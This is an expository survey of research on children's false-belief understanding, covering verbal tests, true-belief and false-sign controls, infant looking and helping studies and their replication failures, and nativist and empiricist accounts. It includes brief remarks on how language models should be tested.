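The left side is the logarithm of the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It is zero at 44 months, when children are right half the time. The equation gives about 33 percent correct at age three, 59 at four and 81 at five. Almost all the tests offered two possible answers, so guessing would give 50 percent. Children up to about 41 months did reliably worse than guessing, and children from about 48 months did reliably better.

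Many features of the test made no measurable difference. Children did equally well on transfer and unexpected-contents stories, with puppets and real people, and whether they were asked where the character would look, what he would think or what he would say. They were also no better at reporting their own earlier false belief than at attributing one to someone else.

Children did better if someone moved the object to trick the character, if the children helped to move it, if the object was gone by the time of the question (for example, because someone had eaten the chocolate), or if the experimenter stated or pictured the character's belief. Each of these four changes roughly doubled the odds of a right answer, which would raise a child's chance of success from 50 percent to between 66 and 68 percent. Performance also varied by country. At the age when American children were right half the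 time, Australian children were right 69 percent of the time and Japanese children 40 percent. But performance rose with age in much the same way in every country.

None of the four changes helped younger children more than older ones. When Wellman and colleagues combined the helpful changes statistically, the predicted scores were reliably above chance only from 40 months of age. Asking the more precise question of where Maxi will look *first* helped only the older children.

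In a study by Sheffield, Sosa and Hudson, Cookie Monster announced, "I think my cookie is in the red box", and the experimenter immediately asked where he thought his cookie was. Children of 30 and 36 months were right more than 85 percent of the time, but they could have done so by repeating his words. In a similar test by John Flavell and colleagues, a character called Ellie said that she thought a hidden cup was white, and three-year-olds who knew it was blue still said that she thought it was blue. Their error is more informative than a right answer would have been, because they made it even though they could have copied the right answer from Ellie.

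### A missing concept or a test that is too hard

On one interpretation of these results, three-year-olds lack the concept of belief. They understand that Maxi wants his chocolate, but not that he acts on beliefs that may be wrong. Wellman and colleagues favour this interpretation. They point out that the test doesn't confuse young children in general, since they pass the control questions and give the same answer on repeated stories about 80 percent of the time. They also argue that if three-year-olds already had the concept but the test obscured it, some easier version should bring the youngest children above chance. Removing the chocolate only brings them up to chance, as we would expect if they no longer had a real location to name and didn't know what else to say.

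On the other reading, three-year-olds have the concept but can't use it under the demands of the test. Alan Leslie, who co-wrote the 1985 study, proposed that a specialised mechanism gives children the notion of belief early in life, while a separate selection process works out what a particular person believes. People's beliefs are mostly true, so the natural first guess is that Maxi thinks the chocolate is where it really is. The child has to inhibit that guess to answer correctly, and the ability to inhibit a tempting response improves a great deal between three and five.

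Bloom and German support this reading with tests that are similarly demanding but don't require children to think about anyone's mind. In one, children have to say where an object would be if some earlier event hadn't happened. In another, they see a marble go into a box, and a screen then hides the box and a basket beside it. In front of the screen, an experimenter puts a second marble into an identical box, then moves that marble to an identical basket. The children have to say where the hidden marble is. Three-year-olds do badly on both tests, so their failure on the Maxi story may have nothing to do with belief.

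Bloom and German also cite a study by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds asked a parent for help getting a toy from a high shelf. They named the toy and gestured towards it more often if the parent had been absent when it was put there. This suggests some sensitivity to what other people know, but a child can notice that a parent missed something without understanding that the parent might believe something false.

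Scholl and Leslie (2001), in *Minds, Modules, and Meta‐Analysis*, replied that the pooled results are methodologically useful but make no theoretical progress on the mechanisms behind theory of mind. They have a point, because if the selection process matures gradually, Leslie's theory also predicts that scores will rise with age, and an easier test could help five-year-olds as much as three-year-olds. But this makes his theory hard to refute with verbal tests, since its defenders can attribute any failure to the test's remaining demands.

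A test can keep the demands the same and change how the child responds. Rhodes and Brandone (2014), in *Three-year-olds' theories of mind in actions and words*, tested 47 three-year-olds in a room with two boxes, each beside its own door. Before going out, an experimenter left a toy in one box and explained that she would come back in by the door next to her toy. In the false-belief condition, the child and a second adult then secretly moved the toy to the other box. When a doorbell rang, the child had to open a door for the experimenter. The children's choice of door took her false belief into account, but their answers didn't when the second adult asked where the experimenter thought the toy was.

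Both responses required the children to remember the same events and resist responding based on the toy's real location, so inhibition alone can't explain why they did better with the door. The result also counts against the view that three-year-olds have no grasp of how a mistaken person will act. Rhodes and Brandone conclude that children have an implicit understanding that can guide action before they can use it in verbal answers. Some researchers claim to find such understanding even in infants. However, Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues (2020) say in *Actions do not speak louder than words* that the infant tests have a mixed replication record, whereas the results of the verbal tests are highly replicable.

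### Children who fail when the character is right

Older children's success may also be misleading. The psychologist William Fabricius argues that four- and five-year-olds pass the test without thinking about beliefs. He proposes that children first go by where the object really is. From about four, they reason that people who have seen what happened will get things right and people who haven't will get them wrong. They conclude that Maxi, who didn't see the move, will be wrong and so won't go to the drawer, which leaves only the cupboard. Fabricius thinks children start working out what Maxi believes only at about six.

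A third location can distinguish Fabricius's rule from belief attribution. Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs* describes an experiment in which Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue box, his mother moves it to a green box, and a red box stays empty throughout. When asked where Maxi would look, young children chose the blue box half the time and the red box half the time. This fits Fabricius's rule, since both boxes are wrong, but not belief attribution, since Maxi has no reason to think the chocolate is in the red box. However, Baron-Cohen and colleagues' 1985 study also offered three places in its second round, and 23 of the 27 preschoolers still chose the right one both times. The study wasn't testing Fabricius's rule, but children following it should have done worse.

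Fabricius's other test uses a character who misses something but still ends up with a true belief. She puts an object in box 1 and leaves. Her sister takes it out, considers box 2, and puts it back in box 1. The character will look in box 1, but a child who reasons "she didn't see, so she'll be wrong" will choose box 2. *Children's difficulty with true belief tasks* (Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy, 2017) reports that Fabricius and colleagues found in 2010 that three-year-olds passed this test and failed the false-belief test, four- to six-year-olds did the opposite, and only children from about six passed both.

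Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy found the same problem in simpler stories. In their true-belief items, the character came back *before* the object moved and watched it move. They tested 153 children and a group of adults, and the adults made no mistakes. The table compares each age group's score with the score expected from guessing.

| Age | False-belief items | True-belief items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | no better than chance | above chance |
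| 3½ | at chance | at chance |
| 4, 5 and 6 | above chance | below chance |
| 8 | above chance | at chance |
| 10 | above chance | above chance |

Across all the children, those who did better on one kind of item tended to do worse on the other (a correlation of −0.42). Fabricius's rule doesn't clearly predict these failures, because the character saw the move. The rule could explain them if children count her as uninformed because she was away earlier, but then "did not see" would cover almost any absence, relevant or not.

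Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy think the question itself misleads some four-year-olds. A character watches an object go into a box, and an adult asks where she will look for it. A four-year-old who has begun to understand other minds may wonder why an adult would ask something so obvious, and decide that the obvious answer must be wrong. Three-year-olds don't think about the adult's reasons and just name the object's location. To test this explanation, they added a second character who missed the move, which gave the adult a reason to ask about the first. Children aged four and up then passed both true-belief and false-belief items, even though they had more to keep track of.

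In *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart*, Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) followed this up with seven experiments. In one, they warned children that some questions were for much younger children and would be very easy. Under some conditions, four- to six-year-olds then passed both kinds of item. This is hard to explain if the children lacked the concept, because the warning couldn't have taught it to them. Another experiment replaced the question with a search for a hidden sticker, guided by a helper who had or hadn't seen someone swap the boxes. Children at every age from four to seven did well when the helper knew about the swap. Only the seven-year-olds also did well when she didn't, so only their results show that children can pass both versions when the odd question is removed.

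Other predictions of the pragmatic explanation failed. If children are puzzled by an adult who already knows the answer, they should do better when the person asking doesn't know. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür tried an adult who came in late, a slow-witted puppet and a puppet that had been asleep, but none clearly helped. A story in which the character's belief changed over time didn't clearly help either. Overall, the evidence favours the pragmatic explanation of these true-belief failures, without showing exactly what puzzles the children. That explanation doesn't account for the result with the red box, where Maxi is mistaken and the question is a sensible one.

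Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy also tested whether children understand that a belief depends on how the believer thinks of an object, as when Lois Lane doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman. A character sees an experimenter put a pen in box 1. While she is away, the child learns that the pen is also a rattle. The character returns and watches the experimenter move the object to box 2, covered so that she hears the rattle but doesn't see the pen. Although she has watched the whole move, she doesn't know that the rattle is the pen, so she should still look for the pen in box 1. Children passed this test from about four, the age at which they passed the ordinary transfer story, whereas they had failed earlier, more complicated tests of this kind until six or even eight.

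### Photographs and signs

The psychologist Deborah Zaitchik devised a test in 1990 of whether children's difficulty is specific to beliefs. An experimenter photographs an object in one place and then moves it. The child has to say where the object is in the photograph. As in the Maxi story, the child has to remember two locations, and the right answer conflicts with where the object is now. But the outdated information is in a photograph, so the child doesn't have to think about anyone's mind.

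Bloom and German report that three-year-olds fail both this test and the false-belief test, whereas older autistic children pass this test and fail the false-belief test. Leslie and Laila Thaiss obtained the result with autistic children in 1992, and others have found it too. If people used one general ability to reason about all outdated records, including beliefs, a child who lacked it should fail both tests. The autistic children seemed to have difficulty only with belief, so Leslie took the result as evidence that reasoning about belief has its own mechanism, which can be impaired while general reasoning is intact.

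Perner and others objected that the photograph isn't false, because it correctly shows where the object was when the experimenter took the picture. Nobody uses it as a claim about where the object is now, whereas Maxi has a wrong belief about where his chocolate is now. A child could therefore pass the photograph test by remembering an earlier scene, without understanding that something can misrepresent the present one.

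In a false-sign test, a signpost shows which of two places an ice-cream van is at. The van moves to the other place, but nobody turns the sign. The child has to say where the sign shows the van to be. A sign has no mind, but unlike a photograph it is supposed to indicate where the van is now, so it becomes false when the van moves. Susan Leekam, Perner and colleagues found that preschoolers' performance on false signs and on false beliefs is closely related. Leekam and Lai-Sang Iao later found that autistic children had difficulty with both. These results suggest that the children may have trouble with misrepresentation in general, and they weaken the case for a mechanism that handles only belief.

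As part of their experiments, Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür gave 31 children aged four to six a photograph test along with the usual belief stories. The children did well whether the photograph was outdated or up to date, but they again failed the true-belief stories. So an obvious question puzzled them only when it was about what someone thinks. Children's results on the false-belief stories were also almost unrelated to their results on the outdated-photograph test (a correlation of 0.03). We would expect this if belief has its own mechanism, but also if the photograph test doesn't involve misrepresentation. Most of the children also passed both tests, which left little room for a correlation to appear.

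### Controls that a pass must survive

Each way of passing without considering Maxi's belief needs its own control.

| Control | A way of answering that it exposes |
|---|---|
| Ask where the object is now and where it was at first | Guessing, or losing track of the story |
| Let the character watch the move | Always naming the first location |
| Add a third place that never held the object | "He didn't see, so he'll be wrong" |
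| Move the object away and back while the character is out | "He didn't see, so he'll be wrong" |
| Leave the belief unstated | Repeating the character's words |
| Ask what the character will tell a friend and a rival | A rule that covers only where people search |

The third location also matters for language models, because the usual score compares only the probabilities of the start and end locations. A model that has only learned to avoid the end location when a character is absent would get a perfect score.

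A child who understands belief may still fail a true-belief item, in which the character watches the move or the object returns to its first place, if the question seems pointless. Including a second character who is mistaken gives the question a purpose. A false-sign item helps to show whether a child's understanding is specific to minds or extends to anything that can misrepresent the world. Passing it doesn't cast doubt on a pass on the belief test, because a child who passes both may understand beliefs perfectly well.

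## Nonverbal false-belief tests in infants

If three-year-olds fail the Maxi story only because the verbal test is too hard for them, a test without a question should show belief attribution at a younger age. Since 2005, psychologists have reported evidence of this in children in their second year, and occasionally in their first. They infer what infants expect from how long the infants look at an event, where they look before it happens, or how they try to help someone.

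### Looking and helping

Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon relied on this in their 2005 study of 15-month-olds. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* (Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois, 2020) describes the procedure. A woman plays with a toy, puts it in a green box, and later reaches into that box twice. The toy then moves to a yellow box, either while she watches or while she is away. Finally, she reaches into one of the boxes and keeps her hand there while an experimenter times how long the infant looks. Infants looked longer when her reach didn't fit her belief about where the toy was. If she had missed the move, they looked longer when she reached into the yellow box, where the toy really was, and if she had seen it, they looked longer when she reached into the green box.

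Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra (2007) recorded where 25-month-olds looked *before* a person acted. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, explain the design. A woman sits behind a panel with two windows, each above a closed box. A bear puppet puts a ball in one box, the windows light up with a chime, and shortly afterwards she reaches through the window above that box. After two practice trials of this kind, each infant sees one of two false-belief stories:

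- The puppet moves the ball from the left box to the right while the woman watches. She then turns away, and the puppet takes the ball and leaves. She should reach for the right box.
- The puppet puts the ball in the left box and the woman turns away. The puppet then moves the ball to the right box, takes it out again and leaves with it. She should reach for the left box.

The windows light up again, the film freezes, and an eye tracker records which window the infant looks at first. Infants who always expect the woman to go to the ball's first location, or always to its last, will be right in only one of the two stories. Since the ball is gone, its real location can't draw their gaze. Southgate and colleagues tested 36 infants but analysed only 20, mostly because the others hadn't looked at the correct window in the second practice trial and so had given no sign of predicting the woman's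 actions. Most of the 20 looked first at the window that matched her false belief.

David Buttelmann and colleagues (2009) instead gave 18-month-olds a chance to help, in an experiment that Wenzel and colleagues describe. An adult put a toy in one of two boxes, and someone moved it to the other. The adult then tried and failed to open the empty box. If the adult had seen the move, infants more often went to the empty box, as if they thought the adult wanted it open for some other reason. If the adult had missed the move, they more often opened the box with the toy, as if they understood that the adult was looking for the toy in the wrong place.

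In a related test from 2010, Southgate and two colleagues had an experimenter put two unfamiliar objects in separate boxes. A second person swapped the objects, either while the experimenter was out of the room or while she watched. She then pointed at one box and asked for the "sefo" inside. If she had missed the swap, the object she wanted was now in the other box. Sixty 17-month-olds took part across three experiments. They mostly chose the object in the other box when she had missed the swap and the one in the box she pointed at when she had seen it.

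### Attempts to repeat the results

Researchers have tried hardest to replicate the two-window test. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) used newly filmed versions of it. Kampis and colleagues, including Southgate and Csibra, used the original films but changed one sound.

| Study | Participants | Tested | Analysed | First look at the correct side |
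|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southgate and colleagues (2007) | 25-month-olds | 36 | 20 | most |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, first experiment | 2- to 3-year-olds | 48 | 20 | 7 |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, second experiment | 25-month-olds | 78 | 17 | 6 |
| Kampis and colleagues | 24- to 26-month-olds | 160 | 49 | 22 |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, second experiment | adults | 115 | 54 | 36 |

In the replications, the children were right 35 times out of 86, when guessing would give 43. They also did badly in the practice trials, where the woman knew where the ball was and the children only had to understand that she wanted it. In the study by Kampis and colleagues, 49 of the 90 children with usable data looked at the correct side in the second practice trial, about as many as would by guessing. So selecting those 49 probably didn't single out the children who understood the woman's goal. Even in the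 original study, only 20 of 31 infants passed this step, and if all 31 had been guessing, at least 20 would have passed about 7 percent of the time.

Kampis and colleagues concluded that the films can't measure whether two-year-olds understand false beliefs, because the films don't reliably lead the children to predict anything. They added that their results don't show whether infants have a theory of mind.

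Wang and Leslie got a more positive result. They showed the original films to children of about three, without excluding those who had failed the practice trial, and 19 of 27 looked first at the correct window. Schuwerk and colleagues point out that this beats chance only on a one-tailed test, which counts only deviations in the expected direction. When they relaxed this exclusion rule in their own data, 28 of 58 children were right.

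The tests that involve helping have a mixed record too. Wenzel and colleagues judge Buttelmann's results at least partly replicable. But they couldn't reproduce the "sefo" results with 48 infants aged 17 months, and they found no evidence of false-belief understanding in three-year-olds, or in two-year-olds given improved versions of the test. Only adults passed. The "sefo" test may underestimate what children understand, because older children do better on verbal false-belief tests than on this one.

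The largest study so far comes from ManyBabies 2, a consortium that includes Baillargeon and others who reported the original findings, as well as researchers who failed to replicate them. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, reports its first results. The full manuscript, then under review, appears in Zimmer's doctoral thesis, *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (2025). The consortium analysed data from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults, from 47 laboratories. It began by testing something simpler than false belief, which was whether viewers distinguish an agent who knows where something is from one who doesn't.

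In the consortium's animated film, a bear chases a mouse through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. The mouse hides in one box and then switches to the other. The bear either sees the switch or is away until the mouse has settled in the second box. It then enters the tunnel, and for four seconds the researchers measure how long viewers look at each exit. Viewers who consider what the bear knows should look more at the mouse's exit when the bear saw the switch. The fitted models give these approximate shares of looking time for that exit:

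| Viewers | Bear knows where the mouse is | Bear doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

Adults differed in the expected direction and toddlers in the opposite one. In the practice trials the toddlers did expect the bear to follow the mouse, so a general failure to predict doesn't explain their result this time. However, the consortium had made the story more complicated than a test of knowledge requires, to match a planned false-belief version, and it warns against drawing firm conclusions from a negative result. While the mouse was switching boxes, adults shifted their gaze between the mouse and the bear almost twice as often as toddlers did, so the toddlers may not have checked whether the bear was watching.

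Adults looked more at the exit beside the empty box when the bear didn't know where the mouse was, though such a bear has no reason to prefer that box. They may have used the rule that Fabricius attributes to young children, that someone who hasn't seen what happened will get it wrong. So even a clear difference between the two conditions doesn't show that viewers attribute a particular belief.

### Explanations that don't require belief

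The positive results may have simpler explanations. Cecilia Heyes suggests that infants in the looking-time tests respond to new arrangements of colours, shapes and movements. When the woman had seen the toy move, infants looked longer at her reach into the green box, even though they had already watched her reach into it several times. The novelty would therefore have to be in the combination, for example because the woman and the toy had last appeared together when the toy was in the yellow box.

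One way to test Heyes's explanation is to remove the earlier events that make some scenes more familiar than others. *Longer looking to agent with false belief* removed them from films from a study by Kovács and colleagues, and found that infants looked longer at an agent with a false belief at seven months but not at six. A more decisive test would keep the scene the same and vary only what the agent can see.

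Király and colleagues came close to this in 2018, in a version of the "sefo" test that Wenzel and colleagues discuss. The experimenter stayed in the room during the swap but wore sunglasses, and the children learned whether the glasses were opaque or transparent. Two-thirds of the 18-month-olds who learned before the swap that she couldn't see through them chose the object that fitted her false belief. Visual novelty alone can't easily explain this. But 18-month-olds who learned about the glasses only after the swap mostly chose the object in the box she pointed at, whether or not she had been able to see the swap. Three-year-olds succeeded in both versions, but the wording may have helped them. The experimenter asked, "Do you remember what I put in here?", which a child could answer by finding that object without considering what she believed.

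Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman explain the infant results by the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. To test this, another adult could tell the woman where the toy has gone, as Tom tells Sally by phone. Only infants who go beyond the rule should then expect her to reach for the new box. But infants who fail this test might just be too young to understand what the other adult said.

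Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill propose that humans have two systems for understanding minds: an early one that is fast and largely automatic, and a later one that is slower, more flexible and makes heavy demands on memory and self-control. The early system tracks what they call *registration*, a relation between an agent, an object and a place. Sally registers the marble in the basket when she encounters it there, and the registration lasts until she encounters it somewhere else. By tracking this, the system can predict that she will go to the basket without representing her as believing anything.

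There is good evidence that infants keep track of what people have encountered. *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* describes a study by Tomasello and Haberl in which an adult excitedly asked for one of three toys. Twelve-month-olds gave her the one she hadn't seen before, although they knew all three. In a similar study, 13-month-olds chose the toy that was new to themselves, and only 19-month-olds chose the one that was new to the adult.

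Registration tracks only which object an agent encountered where, so it should give wrong predictions when it matters how the agent thinks of the object. In Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy's story, the character doesn't know that a pen is also a rattle. A system that relies on registration will wrongly expect her to look for the pen in box 2, where she heard the rattle go, instead of in box 1. If Apperly and Butterfill are right, infants should look towards box 2, and so should adults in their first, automatic looks, even if they answer correctly when asked.

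Buttelmann's infants may have helped because they understood what the adult wanted, rather than what the adult believed. Beate Priewasser and colleagues tested this by adding a third box that was always empty. The adult missed the toy's move, as before, but then tried to open the third box. Someone who thinks the toy is in the first box has no reason to look for it in the third, so infants who considered the adult's belief shouldn't have concluded that the adult was looking for the toy. They opened the box with the toy anyway. This suggests they knew the adult liked the toy and fetched it without considering where the adult thought it was.

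### Whose belief is it?

To test whether 16-month-olds connect a belief to the person who holds it, Burnside and colleagues repeated Onishi and Baillargeon's procedure with one main change. Just before the final reach, they replaced the woman who had handled the toy and seen where it went with a second woman who had seen none of this. The infants had met both women at the start, and the women differed in clothes, hair and glasses. Since the second woman had no grounds for a belief about the toy, infants who attribute beliefs to individuals should have had no expectation about which box she would choose.

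The infants looked longer when the second woman reached into the box that didn't fit the first woman's belief. When that belief was false, they looked for an average of 17.9 seconds if the reach didn't fit it and 13.0 seconds if it did. When the belief was true, the averages were 13.8 and 9.0 seconds, respectively. Burnside and colleagues showed a film of the false-belief version to 40 preschoolers and 30 adults and asked where the second woman would search. Both groups split almost evenly between the boxes.

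The infants probably noticed the new woman, because they looked at the final scene for nearly twice as long as a slightly older group that saw one woman throughout. They may have attributed a belief but failed to connect it to the right person. Or they may have attributed no belief and only responded to new combinations of toys and boxes, which doesn't require tracking who is reaching. Registration doesn't easily explain the result, because the second woman had never encountered the toy. Burnside and colleagues also consider whether the women's waving and eye contact led infants to treat the toy's location as something everyone knew.

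Infants distinguish between people in some ways. In earlier research that Burnside and colleagues review, 13-month-olds who had seen one actor repeatedly choose a toy didn't expect another actor to want the same one. *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* presents evidence that infants expect an individual's actions and communication to be coherent. So infants may assign goals to particular people before they can assign beliefs to them, although evidence about their understanding of other people's preferences is mixed.

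### The defenders' replies

Baillargeon, Rose Scott and others maintain that infants understand false beliefs. They argue, among other things, that many replications differ from the original studies in ways that could matter. In the second experiment by Schuwerk and colleagues, the light and chime lasted two seconds instead of one. In an attempt to repeat the "sefo" test, the person who swapped the objects was in view throughout, which may have made the swap seem less like a trick.

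Differences like these can't explain why Kampis and colleagues failed to replicate the 2007 result with the original films. A defender can reasonably say that those films don't lead children to make predictions, so the failure isn't evidence about belief. But then the 2007 result can't be evidence for belief attribution either, as Kampis and colleagues accept.

The other main reply is that different measures support the same conclusion. Infants seem to take account of false beliefs in how long they look at events, where they look in anticipation and how they help others. *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) adds that toddlers judge agents by their intentions even when a false belief about a toy's location makes an attempt to help fail. Defenders argue that belief attribution explains all these results, whereas sceptics need a different rule for each.

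Burnside and colleagues reply that counting rules is only one way to compare the explanations. Belief attribution needs fewer rules, but behaviour rules need fewer concepts, and a sufficiently general rule could cover several tests. Agreement between measures is also weaker evidence if the individual results are unreliable. Zimmer reports that a 2018 review by Kulke and Rakoczy of 65 published and unpublished replication attempts found more failures and partial successes combined than full successes, whichever method the researchers used.

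### What success and failure can show

We already know that adults attribute beliefs, so testing them can help researchers tell a bad test from a missing ability. In the study by Schuwerk and colleagues, 61 of the 115 adults had to be left out of the analysis, and a third of the rest looked first at the wrong window. A test that misses so many people who have the ability can't show that infants lack it. Adults as a group did distinguish the two conditions of the ManyBabies 2 film, so the toddlers' failure there is more informative.

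The same caution applies to language models. If a model gets a false-belief story wrong, researchers should check whether it can continue a similar story in which everyone knows where the object is. If it can't, the original error may have come from the story's wording or from the model losing track of the object.

Successes also need checking with true-belief trials, because false-belief trials alone can hide a failure. In *Evidence of spontaneous mentalizing in children*, 34 neurotypical children took a test with windows and a cue, like Southgate's. They looked at the correct side more than chance would predict when the agent had a false belief, but not reliably when the agent had a true one.

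Even a reliable difference in looking time needs interpretation, because infants may look longer out of surprise, interest, confusion or preference. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* therefore recommends combining behavioural, neural and physiological measures for participants who can't report what they think. The most useful comparison would test the same infants on several measures. If one ability underlies looking longer, looking ahead and helping, infants who do well on one measure should tend to do well on the others, provided each measure is reliable enough to show the relationship.

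## Nativist and empiricist accounts, and what a learner trained on text can show

The infant experiments bear on the older question of where the concept of belief comes from. Nativists think the concept, or a mechanism dedicated to it, is innate. Empiricists think children build the concept through general learning from experience, conversation and language. Language models have become part of this dispute because they learn from text, without a built-in concept of belief. If children get the concept from the way people talk about beliefs, we can't dismiss a model's ability to reason about beliefs as imitation just because it came from such talk.

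### Nativist accounts

A parent can teach a child the word "dog" by pointing at one, but Sally's belief that her marble is in the basket can't be pointed at. Some rule about behaviour that doesn't mention beliefs will also fit whatever the child sees Sally do. Nativists therefore doubt that a child who lacked the concept of belief could get it from observation.

Alan Leslie first proposed his specialised mechanism in 1987 to explain pretence. A two-year-old who sees her mother talking into a banana doesn't get confused about what bananas are. Leslie suggested that she forms a thought with separate places for a person, an attitude, an object and a description: *Mother – pretends – of this banana – that it is a telephone*. The same structure, with "believes" in place of "pretends", can represent Sally's mistake about her marble. On this account, the structure and the basic attitudes are innate,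 but children learn to work out what a particular person believes and to stop assuming that the belief is true.

Renée Baillargeon, who credits infants with an understanding of false beliefs, thinks that the ability to choose a response is what improves by age four. The philosopher Peter Carruthers agrees and suggests why questions are so hard. To answer the question about Maxi, a child has to track Maxi's belief, work out what the experimenter means, and plan a reply that the experimenter will understand. Carruthers thinks that all three tasks use the same innate system, and that together they can easily overload it in a three-year-old.

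### Empiricist accounts

Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman compare children to scientists, who also form concepts of things they can't see. A young child expects people to act on their desires and on how things really are. This theory predicts wrongly whenever someone looks for something in the wrong place, and a theory that includes beliefs predicts better. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2006 computer model of this process, in which the learner adopts the more complicated theory once its better predictions outweigh its complexity.

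An invented example shows how the trade-off works. Suppose that a child begins by treating the theory with beliefs as 100 times less probable than the simpler one, and that each mistaken search she sees is twice as probable if people act on beliefs. After $n$ such searches, the odds in favour of the theory with beliefs are:

$$\frac{1}{100} \times 2^{n}$$

After seven searches the odds are 128 to 100, so the child should switch. A nativist can reply that the child must be able to formulate both theories before comparing them, and so must already have the concept. Chandra and colleagues suggest that a new concept could become available to her if she notices a recurring pattern in her explanations of what people do, or if she hears a word such as "thinks" and tries to work out what it is for.

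Josef Perner also holds that children acquire the concept of belief at about four, but he thinks they acquire it as part of a more general understanding that something can represent the world, and can represent it incorrectly. Cecilia Heyes compares mindreading to reading print. Nobody is born with a mechanism for reading print, but most people in literate societies learn to read because others teach them. She thinks children similarly learn about beliefs from adults who already talk about them, and that the concepts developed over many generations.

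Jill and Peter de Villiers give grammar the central role. "Mary relaxed after Fred left" can be true only if Fred left, but "Mary thought that Fred left" can be true even if Fred is still in the room. Linguists call "that Fred left" a sentential complement. De Villiers and de Villiers (2025) explain in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* that a sentence with this kind of complement can contain a false claim and still be true as a whole, which makes it well suited to representing what a mistaken person thinks. A mental picture of Fred leaving can't do this by itself, because nothing in the picture marks it as false or as Mary's.

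They think children learn this grammar largely from verbs of speaking. A child can hear what someone says and check whether it is true, as in "You said you fed the dog but you did not!" Even so, three-year-olds find such sentences hard. In one test, an experimenter says, "The woman said she found her slipper. But look, it was really a mouse", and asks what the woman said she found. Three-year-olds answer "mouse", although they have just heard the right answer.

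| Account | Innate | Learned | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | The concept of belief and a mechanism that applies it | Which beliefs particular people have | Difficulty with beliefs that always comes with equal difficulty with signs |
| Baillargeon, Carruthers | The same, in use by the second year | Coping with questions and answers | Infants who keep failing nonverbal tests that adults pass |
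| Gopnik and Wellman | Some early ideas about people, and the ability to revise them | The concept of belief | Belief attribution before a child has had evidence for it |
| Perner | The ability to keep several models of a situation apart | The idea of misrepresentation | Children who grasp false beliefs long before false signs |
| Heyes | General learning, and attention to faces and voices | Concepts of mental states, from other people | Infants who attribute beliefs before they can follow talk about minds |
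| Jill and Peter de Villiers | The capacity to learn grammar, and an early grasp of goals | Complements, and with them explicit reasoning about false beliefs | Children who pass explicit tests without mastering complements |

Reliable infant results would be a serious problem for Heyes and for Gopnik and Wellman, but less of one for de Villiers and de Villiers, whose claim is about explicit reasoning.

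German provides a test of the grammatical account, because its verb for "want" takes the same kind of clause as "think", as if English speakers said "Mother wants that Andreas goes to bed". Perner and colleagues reported in 2003 that German-speaking children understand "want that" well before they understand "say that", "think that" or false beliefs. So the form of the clause can't be what holds children back. De Villiers and de Villiers can reply that children have to master clauses that can be false, and a wish can't be false. But mastering those clauses is hard to separate from understanding misrepresentation, which Perner thinks is what children lack.

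### Knowing without thinking

Jonathan Phillips and colleagues argued in 2021 that children develop the concept of knowledge before the concept of belief. On their view, children can represent that Anne knows where the marble is and Sally doesn't before they can represent Sally as thinking that it is in the basket. Philosophers have often analysed knowledge as justified true belief, which suggests that children would need the concept of belief first.

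Chandra and colleagues make this idea precise with memo, a programming language for modelling how people reason about each other. Its commands include "knows", "wants" and "thinks". The "thinks" command gives an agent a separate description of the world, which can differ from the real world. The "knows" command links the agent to the observer's own record of a fact, so the agent's version can't differ from the observer's. Removing "thinks" and a related command for observing leaves a smaller language that they call memo-junior.

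In the story of the Smarties tube that contains a pencil, a memo program can record "pencil" as the real contents and "sweets" as what a friend outside the room thinks is inside. It then predicts that the friend will guess sweets. Memo-junior can at best link the friend to the observer's record, so, like three-year-olds, it predicts that she will guess a pencil. Memo-junior can still represent different desires. For example, it can model a child who prefers crackers but offers broccoli to an adult who likes it.

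The model specifies exactly what a child might lack, but it isn't independent evidence that three-year-olds lack it. Chandra and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that three-year-olds fail because they can't represent false beliefs, and design memo-junior to match. They add that "knows" takes less code than "thinks", runs faster, and appears more often in memo's 24 published examples (87 times to 43). This fits the view that knowledge is a more basic concept than belief, but the evidence comes from a tool that adults wrote for research. Some findings about children fit less well. Rhodes and Brandone's three-year-olds chose the door that fitted an adult's mistaken belief, and the toddlers in the ManyBabies 2 study didn't show the expected sensitivity to what the bear knew.

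Nativists and empiricists can both accept that the concept of knowledge comes before the concept of belief, since either could be innate or learned. The distinction also matters for language models, because a model could represent that Sally doesn't know about the move without representing where she thinks the marble is. In a story with two locations, it could still answer "basket" by elimination, as Fabricius thinks young children do.

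### Does language cause false-belief understanding?

Children with better language do better on false-belief tests. De Villiers and de Villiers report the results of a 2007 meta-analysis by Milligan and colleagues, which compared several measures of language by how much of the variation in false-belief scores each accounted for:

| Measure of language | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Understanding of single words | 12% |
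| Meaning more generally | 23% |
| General language ability | 27% |
| Grammar | 29% |
| Memory for complements | 44% |

Complements rank well ahead, but fewer studies measured them, and the complement test resembles a false-belief test because in both the child has to report something false while knowing the truth. A 2017 review by Farrar and colleagues was less favourable to complements, finding that general language ability was the better explanation in 10 of the 18 studies that measured both. Six of those ten involved children learning Cantonese or Korean, in which a verb can itself signal that a belief is false.

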